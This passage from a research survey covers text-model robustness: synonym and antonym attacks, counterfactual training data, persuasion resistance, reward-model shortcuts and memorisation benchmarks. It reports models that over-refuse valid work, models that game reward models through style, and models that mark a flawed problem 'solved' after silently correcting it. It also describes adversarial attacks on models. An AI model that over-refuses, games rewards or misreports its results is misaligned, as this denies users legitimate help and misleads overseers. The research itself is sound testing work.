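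A model can be far too stable and still do well on ordinary tests if the data contain a shortcut. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task. One feature, x₁, is either +½ or −½, and its sign determines the correct label. Another, x₂, is either +1 or −1 and matches the label in nearly all the data. A classifier that uses only x₂ is accurate, and it appears very robust because a change of 0.99 can't reverse the sign of x₂. But a change of just over ½ can reverse the sign of x₁, which changes the correct label without changing the classifier's answer. Training for stability at a radius of 0.99 therefore favours x₂ over x₁, the feature that determines the label.

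### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in language models. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and attacked them in two ways. A synonym attack could replace any number of words with synonyms and succeeded if the model's answer changed. An antonym attack could replace one word with its opposite and succeeded if the answer stayed the same.

They compared ordinary training with two methods that use only synonyms. A2T searches for synonym edits that fool the model and trains on them. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms throughout training. The table also includes the better version of their own method, balanced training, which uses both synonyms and antonyms. All figures are percentages:

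| Model | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT | A2T | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| BERT | SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT | Balanced | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa | A2T | 87.0 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| RoBERTa | SAFER | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
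| RoBERTa | Balanced | 87.4 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

Training with SAFER made BERT and RoBERTa much less sensitive to synonyms, but antonym attacks succeeded more often, by about 6 percentage points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. BERT's ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so a tester who checked only accuracy and synonyms would have missed its greater vulnerability to antonym attacks.

Some of the rise may not be real damage, because some antonyms don't change the correct label. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, changing "great" weather to "bad" doesn't affect whether "we should have some outdoor activities" follows from "we should go out and have fun". A more stable model would keep its original answer more often, both when that answer is still correct and when it is now wrong.

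#### How balanced training works

For each training item x, balanced training creates a synonym version x_s and an antonym version x_a. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, called its representation. Let d be the distance between two representations, from 0 to 1. The version of the method shown in the table minimises

L = L_task + λ · max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a)),

where L_task is the ordinary training loss, λ sets the weight of the new term, and m is a margin. The new term reaches zero only when the antonym version is farther from x than the synonym version by at least m. Suppose m is 1, the synonym version is at distance 0.1 and the antonym version is at 0.3. The term is then 0.8, and training pulls the synonym version closer and pushes the antonym version away.

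To address misaligned distances, the model learns a distance measure in which a change of meaning counts for more than a change of wording, instead of using a fixed measure such as the number of changed words.

Compared with ordinary training, balanced training made both attacks less successful, with little or no loss of accuracy. However, it protected against synonym attacks much less than SAFER did. For BERT, SAFER cut the success rate of synonym attacks by 26 points and balanced training cut it by 11. For RoBERTa, the reductions were 21 and 3 points.

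The gain on antonyms is also narrower than it looks. A model counts as resisting an antonym attack if it changes its answer, even to a wrong one, and the extra term in the loss doesn't teach it which label is correct. Training and testing also used the same method to choose synonyms and antonyms, so the results don't show how well the models would handle other kinds of edits.

### How general is the trade-off?

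The trade-off does not always occur. A2T, the other method that trains only on synonyms, barely affected the success rate of antonym attacks on MNLI. On a dataset of duplicate questions, it made BERT more robust to both kinds of attack, reducing the success rate of synonym attacks from 21.2% to 14.7% and that of antonym attacks from 44.9% to 36.3%. On the same dataset, SAFER raised the success rate of antonym attacks to 50.1%. The trade-off also depends on the kind of edit. When Chen and colleagues added or removed "not" instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off on duplicate questions but no significant one on MNLI.

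Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *CLINE*, provide separate evidence with better labels, because people wrote the label-changing edits. They used a training method called FreeLB, which slightly shifts the numbers that represent each word while keeping the label fixed. The table shows accuracy before and after adding FreeLB, in per cent:

| Model and task | Synonym attacks | Contrast sets |
|---|---|---|
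| BERT, film reviews | 88.7 → 91.9 | 89.8 → 87.7 |
| BERT, SNLI | 48.6 → 56.1 | 73.0 → 71.4 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 93.9 → 95.2 | 93.0 → 92.6 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 55.1 → 58.1 | 75.2 → 74.6 |

All four models improved on synonyms and got worse on contrast sets, but the losses were small. RoBERTa's score fell by 0.4 points, which amounts to two of the 488 edited film reviews.

Wang and colleagues then gave RoBERTa extra training on both kinds of edit before it learned any particular task. A program made one version of each text with synonyms or related words and another with antonyms or random words. The model learned to spot the replaced words and to keep the original closer to the first version than to the second. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points on four contrast sets and by about 0.5 points on four sets of synonym attacks. Some of this gain may have come simply from the extra training,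 which ordinary RoBERTa didn't get.

#### Training dialogue models

Niu and Bansal found that training on edited conversations could also improve a model's ordinary performance. They trained two dialogue models, VHRED and Reranking-RL, on conversations about technical problems with the Ubuntu operating system. For label-preserving edits, such as paraphrases and grammatical mistakes, they kept the original reply as the correct one.

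For label-changing edits, they had no new correct reply, so they trained the models to make the old one less likely. Let s be the original message, a the edited message and t the reply to the original. The extra loss for each item was

max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s)),

with M set to 0.1. It is zero only when the model finds the reply sufficiently more likely after the original message than after the edited one. If the edit turns "install" into "uninstall", for example, the model has to become less inclined to give the old installation advice.

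Training on all the label-preserving edits together raised VHRED's F1 score for technical actions on ordinary messages from 5.94 to 6.74. Training on negation raised Reranking-RL's score from 5.67 to 6.10, but VHRED's increase was not statistically significant. When Niu and Bansal replaced the edited messages with random ones, neither model's score changed significantly, which suggests that the label-changing edits caused the gain.

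These results show that training on either kind of edit can help a model with ordinary messages. They don't show whether training on one kind worsens the other failure. Niu and Bansal trained separately on each label-changing edit, and their combined run used only label-preserving edits.

### Training only on edits that change the answer

The opposite imbalance can make a model over-sensitive. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) shows this for models that match captions to pictures. In the training it examines, every edit to a caption changed its meaning so that it no longer matched the picture. The models therefore learned to give low scores to edited captions in general, including those that still described the picture correctly.

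Training a model on some label-changing edits can also fail to prepare it for others. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace this to editors who change only some of the features that matter. In one of their examples, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. If an editor changes "eating" to "drinking", the hypothesis contradicts the premise.

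The word "two" now appears once with each label. A model that learns from how often words occur with each label would treat the number of children as irrelevant, and could then miss the contradiction when another editor changes "two" to "three".

Joshi and He prove a version of this for a simple linear model with three groups of features. Groups r₁ and r₂ really determine the label, while s is a shortcut:

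1. In the original data, all three groups predict the label, so the model uses all of them.
2. If editors reverse r₁ and r₂ whenever they reverse the label, s appears equally often with both labels. The model correctly learns to ignore it.
3. If editors reverse only r₁, then r₂ also appears equally often with both labels. The model learns to ignore r₂ along with the shortcut.

In the third case, the model can end up worse than if it had never seen the edits. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average values of r₁ and r₂ for one of the two labels. If all the features have unit variance and ‖μ₁‖² + ‖μ₂‖² = 1, and the shortcut's average also has length 1, incomplete edits do more harm than good whenever

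‖μ₁‖² < (1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.767.

Roughly speaking, the edits have to cover more than three quarters of what really determines the label.

Joshi and He found a similar pattern with real edits. They trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI pairs and 700 edited versions, all made with the same type of edit, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. Accuracy on different types of edit, in per cent, was:

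| Training data | Words inserted | Words replaced | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs only | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Pairs with inserted words | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
| Pairs with replaced words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |

Each model did best on the type of edit it had trained on and worse than the baseline on the other two. On BoolQ, however, a model trained on replaced words beat the baseline on all five types of edit tested. For models trained on SNLI, accuracy on a different inference dataset rose as the training edits became more varied, even though the number of training examples stayed the same.

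The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. In the SNLI revisions, hypotheses containing words such as "not" were even more likely to be contradictions than in the original data. On MNLI pairs where the hypothesis contained such a word but was not a contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on revised ones. Li and colleagues' models, which scored 99% on tense edits after retraining, may have learned a similar shortcut.

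### Training newer models on both kinds of change

Ismailov and Asanova argue for training that rewards both kinds of robustness at once, which they call "differential sensitivity". Two recent studies test versions of this idea, one in conversation and one in the models that score answers.

#### Knowing when to give way

When somebody disagrees with a model in a conversation, the model can fail in ways similar to those in robustness tests, by dropping a correct answer or keeping a wrong one. The situation differs slightly from a robustness test because the disagreement doesn't change the correct answer.

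Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, generated training data by having two small models debate trivia questions. They trained some models only to resist wrong claims and others both to resist wrong claims and to accept right ones. They then measured how often each model ended with the right answer, in per cent:

| Model | Training | Faced with a wrong claim | Faced with a right correction |
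|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 25.3 | 65.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Resist only | 64.7 | 22.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Both | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Both | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Training Mistral only to reject wrong claims made it better at doing so but much worse at accepting right ones. Training it to do both kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss. The larger Llama model improved at both with balanced training. Training it only to reject wrong claims didn't make it better at rejecting them, partly because in some runs it learned to refuse to answer.

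When the researchers replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained Llama's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. After training only to resist, accuracy fell by just 0.4 points, from 43.9% to 43.5%. A test that measured only stability would have missed how low accuracy was before the challenge. With balanced training, accuracy was about 73% both before and after the challenge.

The balanced models seem to have learned more than a fixed tendency to agree or disagree. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative were alone enough to predict with about 96% accuracy whether it would switch. It tended to switch when the alternative seemed more plausible.

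#### Reward models

A reward model scores the answers of a language model, and developers use these scores in training. If it gives higher scores to long or neatly formatted answers, the language model can learn to produce those instead of better ones. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present a method called Crome that trains reward models on two kinds of pair:

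- **Pairs that differ in quality.** A language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
- **Pairs that should tie.** The researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question, so that neither is useful. The reward model learns to give them equal scores, whatever their length or style.

For a tied pair, let Δ be the difference between the two scores and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is

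−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when Δ = 0. The method doesn't require anyone to list the irrelevant features in advance. This is useful because a developer may not know which shortcuts a reward model has learned.

Reward models built on Gemma 2 9B scored 87.8% with Crome and 81.2% with ordinary training on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. Crome also beat an earlier robust method on 21 of 23 kinds of rewrite in a second benchmark, which rewrites items without changing their meaning. Srivastava and colleagues also tried several ways of making tied pairs, including paraphrases. Every version with ties did better on average on both benchmarks than training only on pairs that differed in quality.

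This is good evidence that adding label-preserving examples to label-changing ones helps. It is weaker evidence that Crome fixes both failures, because the second benchmark contains only rewrites that preserve meaning, and RewardBench measures general accuracy without isolating small edits that make an answer worse.

One-sided measurements remain a risk with reward models. *DynaCF* (2026) alters features such as the formatting, length and tone of the preferred answer, then measures how much that answer's lead over the rejected one changes and whether the preference reverses. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would get a perfect result on both measures.

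*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) trains language models to respond consistently when a user's demographic details are irrelevant. Its method retains most of the gain in helpfulness from ordinary training, which gives some assurance that the models don't become consistent by giving everyone the same useless answer. A more direct check would use questions where those details matter, such as a medical question whose answer depends on the patient's age.

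Training on both kinds of edit also requires reliable labels. If a harmless edit is wrongly given a new label, the model learns to change its answer when it should not. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compares people's judgements of whether an edit has changed the label with automatic judges' decisions. Even the best type of automatic judge differed from people by about 23% on average, and the paper concludes that generating such training data automatically still requires human oversight.

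## Applying both kinds of test to current language models

Current language models differ from the classifiers in many earlier studies in two ways that affect testing. They write free text instead of choosing a label, and their training data may have included the source item and its solution.

Free text allows more kinds of reply. If an edit makes a problem impossible, a model can say so, solve the old problem without noticing the change, or point out the flaw and then solve a corrected version. A program that compares only final numbers would count a model as wrong whether it missed the flaw or explained it.

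A language model can answer a famous puzzle correctly by working it out or by recalling the solution from its training data. It will usually pass a light paraphrase either way, because the puzzle is still recognisable. A small edit that changes the answer can distinguish the two, because a model that is recalling the solution gives the old answer instead of the new one.

Recall can cause both over-sensitivity and over-stability. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tests models on well-known probability paradoxes. Many models did worse when the story changed but the probabilities stayed the same. In an altered puzzle where the right choice was not to switch, several models still gave the classic answer, "switch". Some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle even when it was disguised.

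### MATH-Perturb: edits that break the solution method

MATH is a public collection of problems from American high school competitions. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of its hardest problems and edited each in two ways. A "simple" edit leaves the original solution method usable, while a "hard" edit makes it stop working. Both edits change the answer but stay close to the original wording.

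In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of those give three people in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. A simple edit could change ten people to twelve, and the same method would give 12/220, or 3/55.

In the hard edit, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the question asks for the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now be in the middle, which is true of 20 of the 720 ordered choices, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the problem right in 10 of 20 runs. In three of the other ten, it reasoned that the three must be sitting consecutively and answered 1/12.

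The full test covered 18 models. Accuracy for five of them, in per cent, was:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The strongest models did almost as well on the simple edits as on the original problems, so they were not just reciting final answers. Their lower scores on the hard edits are more difficult to interpret, because the annotators designed those edits to require more advanced skills. Even a model that had never seen MATH would probably do worse on them than on the originals.

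The errors themselves are better evidence of recall. Huang and colleagues looked at problems where a model had solved the original or the simple edit but failed the hard edit. After inspecting 20 of these errors by hand, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. If the 40% holds for all 56 of o1-mini's errors of this kind, memorisation caused it to fail about 22 of the 279 problems.

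One of o1-mini's errors is hard to explain by the difficulty of the problem. The original problem asked for all the integers that satisfy an equation, while the edited version changed the equation and asked for only the smallest. In 5 of 20 runs, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13. This suggests it was answering the original question, although carelessness could produce the same mistake.

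Counting repeated answers would miss most of these failures. Only 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors on hard edits matched the original answer, and only 13 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 171 did. A model can reuse the original problem's method and still get a new wrong number. Tests that change only a number can expose a memorised answer, but they would usually miss a memorised method because it would still work. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), for example, applies a one-number change and a paraphrase to the same solved problems.

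Showing a model the original problem and its solution can also mislead it. When shown both, o1-mini solved 24 hard edits it had previously failed but got 24 others wrong that it had previously solved, so its accuracy stayed at 78.5%. Some of these differences were probably due to chance, since o1-mini's answers to the same problem varied between runs.

### RoR-Bench: one changed condition

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used much easier problems. Its Chinese benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems, mostly brain-teasers and children's puzzles. In each pair, annotators changed a condition so that the original approach no longer worked.

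In one original problem, two cars set off towards each other from cities 300 kilometres apart, at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour. They meet after about 2.3 hours (300 ÷ 130). Changing one Chinese character makes the cars drive away from each other, so the correct answer is that they never meet. OpenAI's o1 failed the edited problem in both Chinese and English.

Yan and colleagues ran each problem five times and used GPT-4o to mark the answers. They also repeated the test with an instruction saying that the problems were correct and that the model should follow the wording literally. The scores, in per cent, were:

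| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |

Reasoning at length before answering made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% on the edited problems with its reasoning mode on and 26.8% with it off. Models did worst on the 32 edited problems that had no solution, where none scored above 15%.

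The instruction tests whether models take the edit for a typing error and answer the question they think the user meant. This is plausible, because the edited car problem still asks how many hours the cars will take to meet. The average gap between original and edited problems was 52 points without the instruction and 47 with it, so most of the failures remained. But the instruction is an imperfect control, because telling a model that a problem is correct may also suggest that the problem has a solution.

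The instruction raised Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on edited problems from 20.9% to 31.9%, but lowered its score on the originals from 81.9% to 44.4%. Models given the instruction often became too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned what "fair" meant and gave no definite answer.

The gap is large partly because the researchers picked original problems that leading models could already solve, which guarantees high scores on them. This selection can't explain a fall of more than 50 points on problems meant for children, though the study has no human scores to confirm that the edited versions are easy.

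### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) include human scores in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer would work.

In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish, and one father says that everyone can have one. The answer is that there are only three people: a grandfather, his son and his grandson. In the edited version they catch four fish, so there are four people. A model that still gives the original answer is wrong, because three people would have a fish left over.

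Nine models answered every item ten times, and 100 people answered six items each. The last column shows a separate test, in which the models saw the first 40% of each genuine riddle and had to continue it word for word. All figures are percentages:

| | Genuine riddles right | Edited riddles right | Riddles continued almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
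| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 | |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | |

The continuation test gives direct evidence of recall. For each standard deviation increase in how well a model could reproduce a particular riddle, its odds of answering correctly rose by 43% on the genuine riddle and fell by 24% on the edited version.

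A model that can reproduce a riddle can still answer an edited version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it got 86% of the edited versions right. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without their reasoning modes, so the results don't show how much reasoning would have helped.

The comparison with people is also limited, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. The results show that the edited riddles are easy for people new to them, but not how well people would do if they were as familiar with the originals as the models were.

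Open-ended answers made the riddles harder to mark. In another pair, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, so the obvious answer is that Monday follows Sunday, but a horse called Sunday is still logically possible. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer per riddle, but later decided to accept valid alternatives too. Models did worse on the edited riddles under both marking rules.

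Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *PHANTOM RECALL* by rewriting a puzzle whenever a model gave an unintended but valid answer. Five open-weight models then solved between 33 and 74 of the 149 altered puzzles. Rewriting removes only the unfair failures that a model's answer brings to light.

### Recall and its rivals

A wrong answer to an edited problem has at least three explanations besides recall. The new problem may be harder, the model may take the edit for a mistake, or the wording may suggest a trick. The three main studies control for different ones:

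| Study | Harder problem | Edit taken for a mistake | Wording that suggests a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Perturb, by Huang and colleagues | No control: hard edits are harder by design | No control | No control, but less of a worry in competition mathematics |
| RoR-Bench, by Yan and colleagues | Easy problems, but no human scores | Instruction to read literally | No control |
| *The Riddle Riddle*, by Fascendini and colleagues | Human scores | No control | People read the same wording |

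A stronger control for difficulty is to keep the edited problem's logic and change its setting. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does this with famous puzzles edited to be trivial. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour, and the answer is no.

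The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can now pair off and all turn maroon, so the answer is yes. A third version tells the same easy story about football fans who switch teams when they meet. On 64 puzzles with all three versions, accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | Original | Trivial version | Same logic, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
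| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models in this comparison did better in the new setting than on the trivial version, by 5 to 19 percentage points. The logic is the same in both, so difficulty can't explain the gap, and familiar wording does hurt performance. But familiarity explains only part of the failures, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got 45% of the trivial versions wrong and still got 34% wrong in the new setting. For o3, the 5-point gap is about three puzzles.

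Even this design can't distinguish a model that recalls the original answer from one that assumes the user misquoted the puzzle. Both depend on recognising the chameleon puzzle, which the new setting prevents. To separate them, researchers need to give the model an explicit instruction, as in RoR-Bench, or examine how it explains its answer.

Habits learned from similar material are another competing explanation. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removes information from 53 puzzles about unfamiliar languages and finds that models give answers that contradict the remaining information. A model might have memorised the published solution, or it might be assuming that the language works like a better-known one. The study doesn't test which explanation is correct.

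Models also do not recall the answer to every public puzzle. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removes clues from published logic puzzles so that several solutions become valid, including the original one. Models that had memorised the original solutions should favour them. Three open-weight models chose them only 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points more often than expected, well within the margin of error. Nobody knows whether these models saw the puzzles in training, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings about famous riddles apply to every public benchmark.

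### Models from the second half of 2026

The best evidence on newer models comes from engineering problems. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems and tested the models that companies were offering at the end of September 2026. One problem in each pair is valid, and the other is impossible because of a single changed value or assumption. Two independent solvers checked every answer. Because the problems are new, models have no famous solution to recall, so the test measures whether they notice the change.

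In one pair of problems, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 millimetres. The valid problem includes a gauge reading that matches this lift, while the impossible one includes a reading of 2.84 millimetres downward. GPT-6 Astra rejected the impossible problem. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction but ignored the gauge, gave the answer for the lifted beam and marked the problem "solved". Claude Sonnet 5, an older model, treated the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.

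GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, Fable 5.1 rejected 27 and Opus 5 rejected 23, while the older Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 rejected 7 and 3. Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 problems in total, but in 11 of those cases the model stated the flaw and then solved a corrected problem.

These replies show that strong models do correct supposed mistakes. Whether this counts as a failure depends on who or what uses the answer. A program that reads only the word "solved" will miss a problem that an engineer reading the whole reply can see. AI raters classified the replies, supported by a numerical check of the answers, and 8 of the 12 misses involved the same kind of beam.

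The newer models also sometimes failed to mention a flaw at all. On 20 simpler impossible problems, the same three models failed to reject the problem in 23 of 60 replies, and 12 of those 23 did not mention the flaw.

The result of a single run can also be misleading. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in a new run soon afterwards. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the company had changed the model or the model's answers varied that much between runs.

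The strongest models of late 2026 therefore notice most changes of this kind, but not reliably enough to make testing unnecessary. Much of the earlier evidence came from models without extended reasoning, but FLUKE found that reasoning models also struggled with negation. The mechanics problems have no famous originals, so they do not show how often the newest models would respond to an edited riddle with the original riddle's answer.

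### Both tests for reward models

A reward model should ignore changes of wording and respond to changes of quality. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested the first requirement with 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench. Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The researchers usually made the same kind of edit to both answers and checked whether the reward model still preferred the better one.

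One prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The better answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the worse one lists three animals. A paraphrase changes the request to two species that inhabit the sea and rewords both answers. Other edits add typing errors, quotation marks or spaces around punctuation.

All ten reward models lost accuracy. Of the seven that output a score directly, the best one fell from first place under 18 of the 28 edits. In the mathematics items, the better answer always had its final number in a box and the worse one had it under an "Answer" heading, so a model could pick the better answer by its format. One edit swapped the two formats, which could lower accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

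Some of the other edits are less convincing as invariance tests. One adds the comment "bad" after each line of the better program and "good" after each line of the worse one. The programs still run as before, but a reviewer could fairly object to a misleading comment.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer y and its paraphrase ỹ. If r is the model's score and s is the score in the training data, the loss is

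(r(y) − s)² + α · (r(y) − r(ỹ))²,

where α, usually 10, sets the weight of the paraphrase term. The first term keeps the model from simply giving every answer the same score. Accuracy on two parts of the benchmark, in per cent, was:

| Items | Training | Original | Edited | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations | Standard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Difficult conversations | With paraphrases | 66.4 | 57.7 | 8.7 |
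| Safety | Standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 |
| Safety | With paraphrases | 78.9 | 73.1 | 5.8 |

The drop in accuracy on difficult conversations roughly halved, but more than half of that reduction came from a lower score on the original items. On safety, the new model looks more robust even though it scored lower on both the original and the edited items. Better evidence that the training helped comes from a test in which the researchers used each reward model to choose the best of many answers. A language model acting as judge preferred the new model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons.

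*RM-Bench* (2024) tests both requirements together. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each of the roughly 1,330 prompts in *RM-Bench* has a better and a worse answer, both written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Comparing every better version with every worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is "easy" if the better answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" if the styles match, and "hard" if the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

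Three imaginary reward models show why the separate scores matter:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only content | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prefers elaborate style and guesses when styles match | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Always guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A reward model that follows style can have the same average accuracy as one that guesses, but it will score lower on the hard comparisons, where style favours the worse answer. *RM-Bench* tests nearly 40 reward models and finds that even the best of 2024 struggled to beat chance on these comparisons.

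### Why refusal tests need two sides

A language model should refuse some requests and answer others that look much like them. XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests this with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), contain words that could sound dangerous. Replacing "a Python process" with "a person" would make the request unsafe.

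A model that refuses every prompt gets a perfect score on the unsafe ones, and a model that never refuses gets a perfect score on the safe ones, so either could look ideal on a test that used only one kind of prompt, as the model that always answered "positive" did on rewritten film reviews. A score pooled across both kinds wouldn't show which fault a model has. On XSTest, a model that never refused would be right on 56% of the prompts, and one that always refused would be right on 44%.

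*RM-Bench* applies the same idea to reward models. It has 441 safety items, according to *RM-R1* (2025). The better answer is a refusal in some items and a helpful reply in others, so a reward model that always prefers refusals will fail the second group.

Yang and Wang's mechanics problems are a real example, although the reason to refuse is a flaw in the problem rather than a danger. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the 30 impossible problems, more than Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5. But it also rejected 14 of the 30 valid ones, each time only because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, it solved none, while Opus 4.8 solved 19. On a test with only impossible problems, gpt-oss-120b would have ranked above Opus 4.8.

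Two-sided scoring also shows what a remedy costs. Yang and Wang changed the reply form so that models could mark a problem "flawed" and say why. They compared the new form with the old one on the same 30 pairs:

| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |

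All three models reached a perfect score on the impossible problems, but only Opus 5 did so without scoring lower on the valid ones. Sonnet 5.5 got one fewer pair fully right than before.
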